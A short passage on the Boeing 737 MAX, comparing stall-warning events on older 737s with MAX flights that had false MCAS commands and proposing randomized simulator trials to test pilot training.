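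Boeing's records allow a rough comparison between the MAX and older 737s. They list 26 stall-warning events on the older models between 2001 and 2018, none recorded as a crash. Three MAX flights are known to have had a false stall warning followed by false MCAS commands, and two of them crashed. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007), and it suggests the design was responsible, since pilots of both models had learned much the same procedures. However, Boeing's list leaves out Lion Air 610, so it may omit other crashes too.

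Researchers could test training more fairly by randomly assigning crews to receive no information, a bulletin or simulator practice, then giving them all the same unexpected fault in a simulator. The results could include crews that coped, which accident files mostly omit, but no simulator would reproduce the fear of a real dive.
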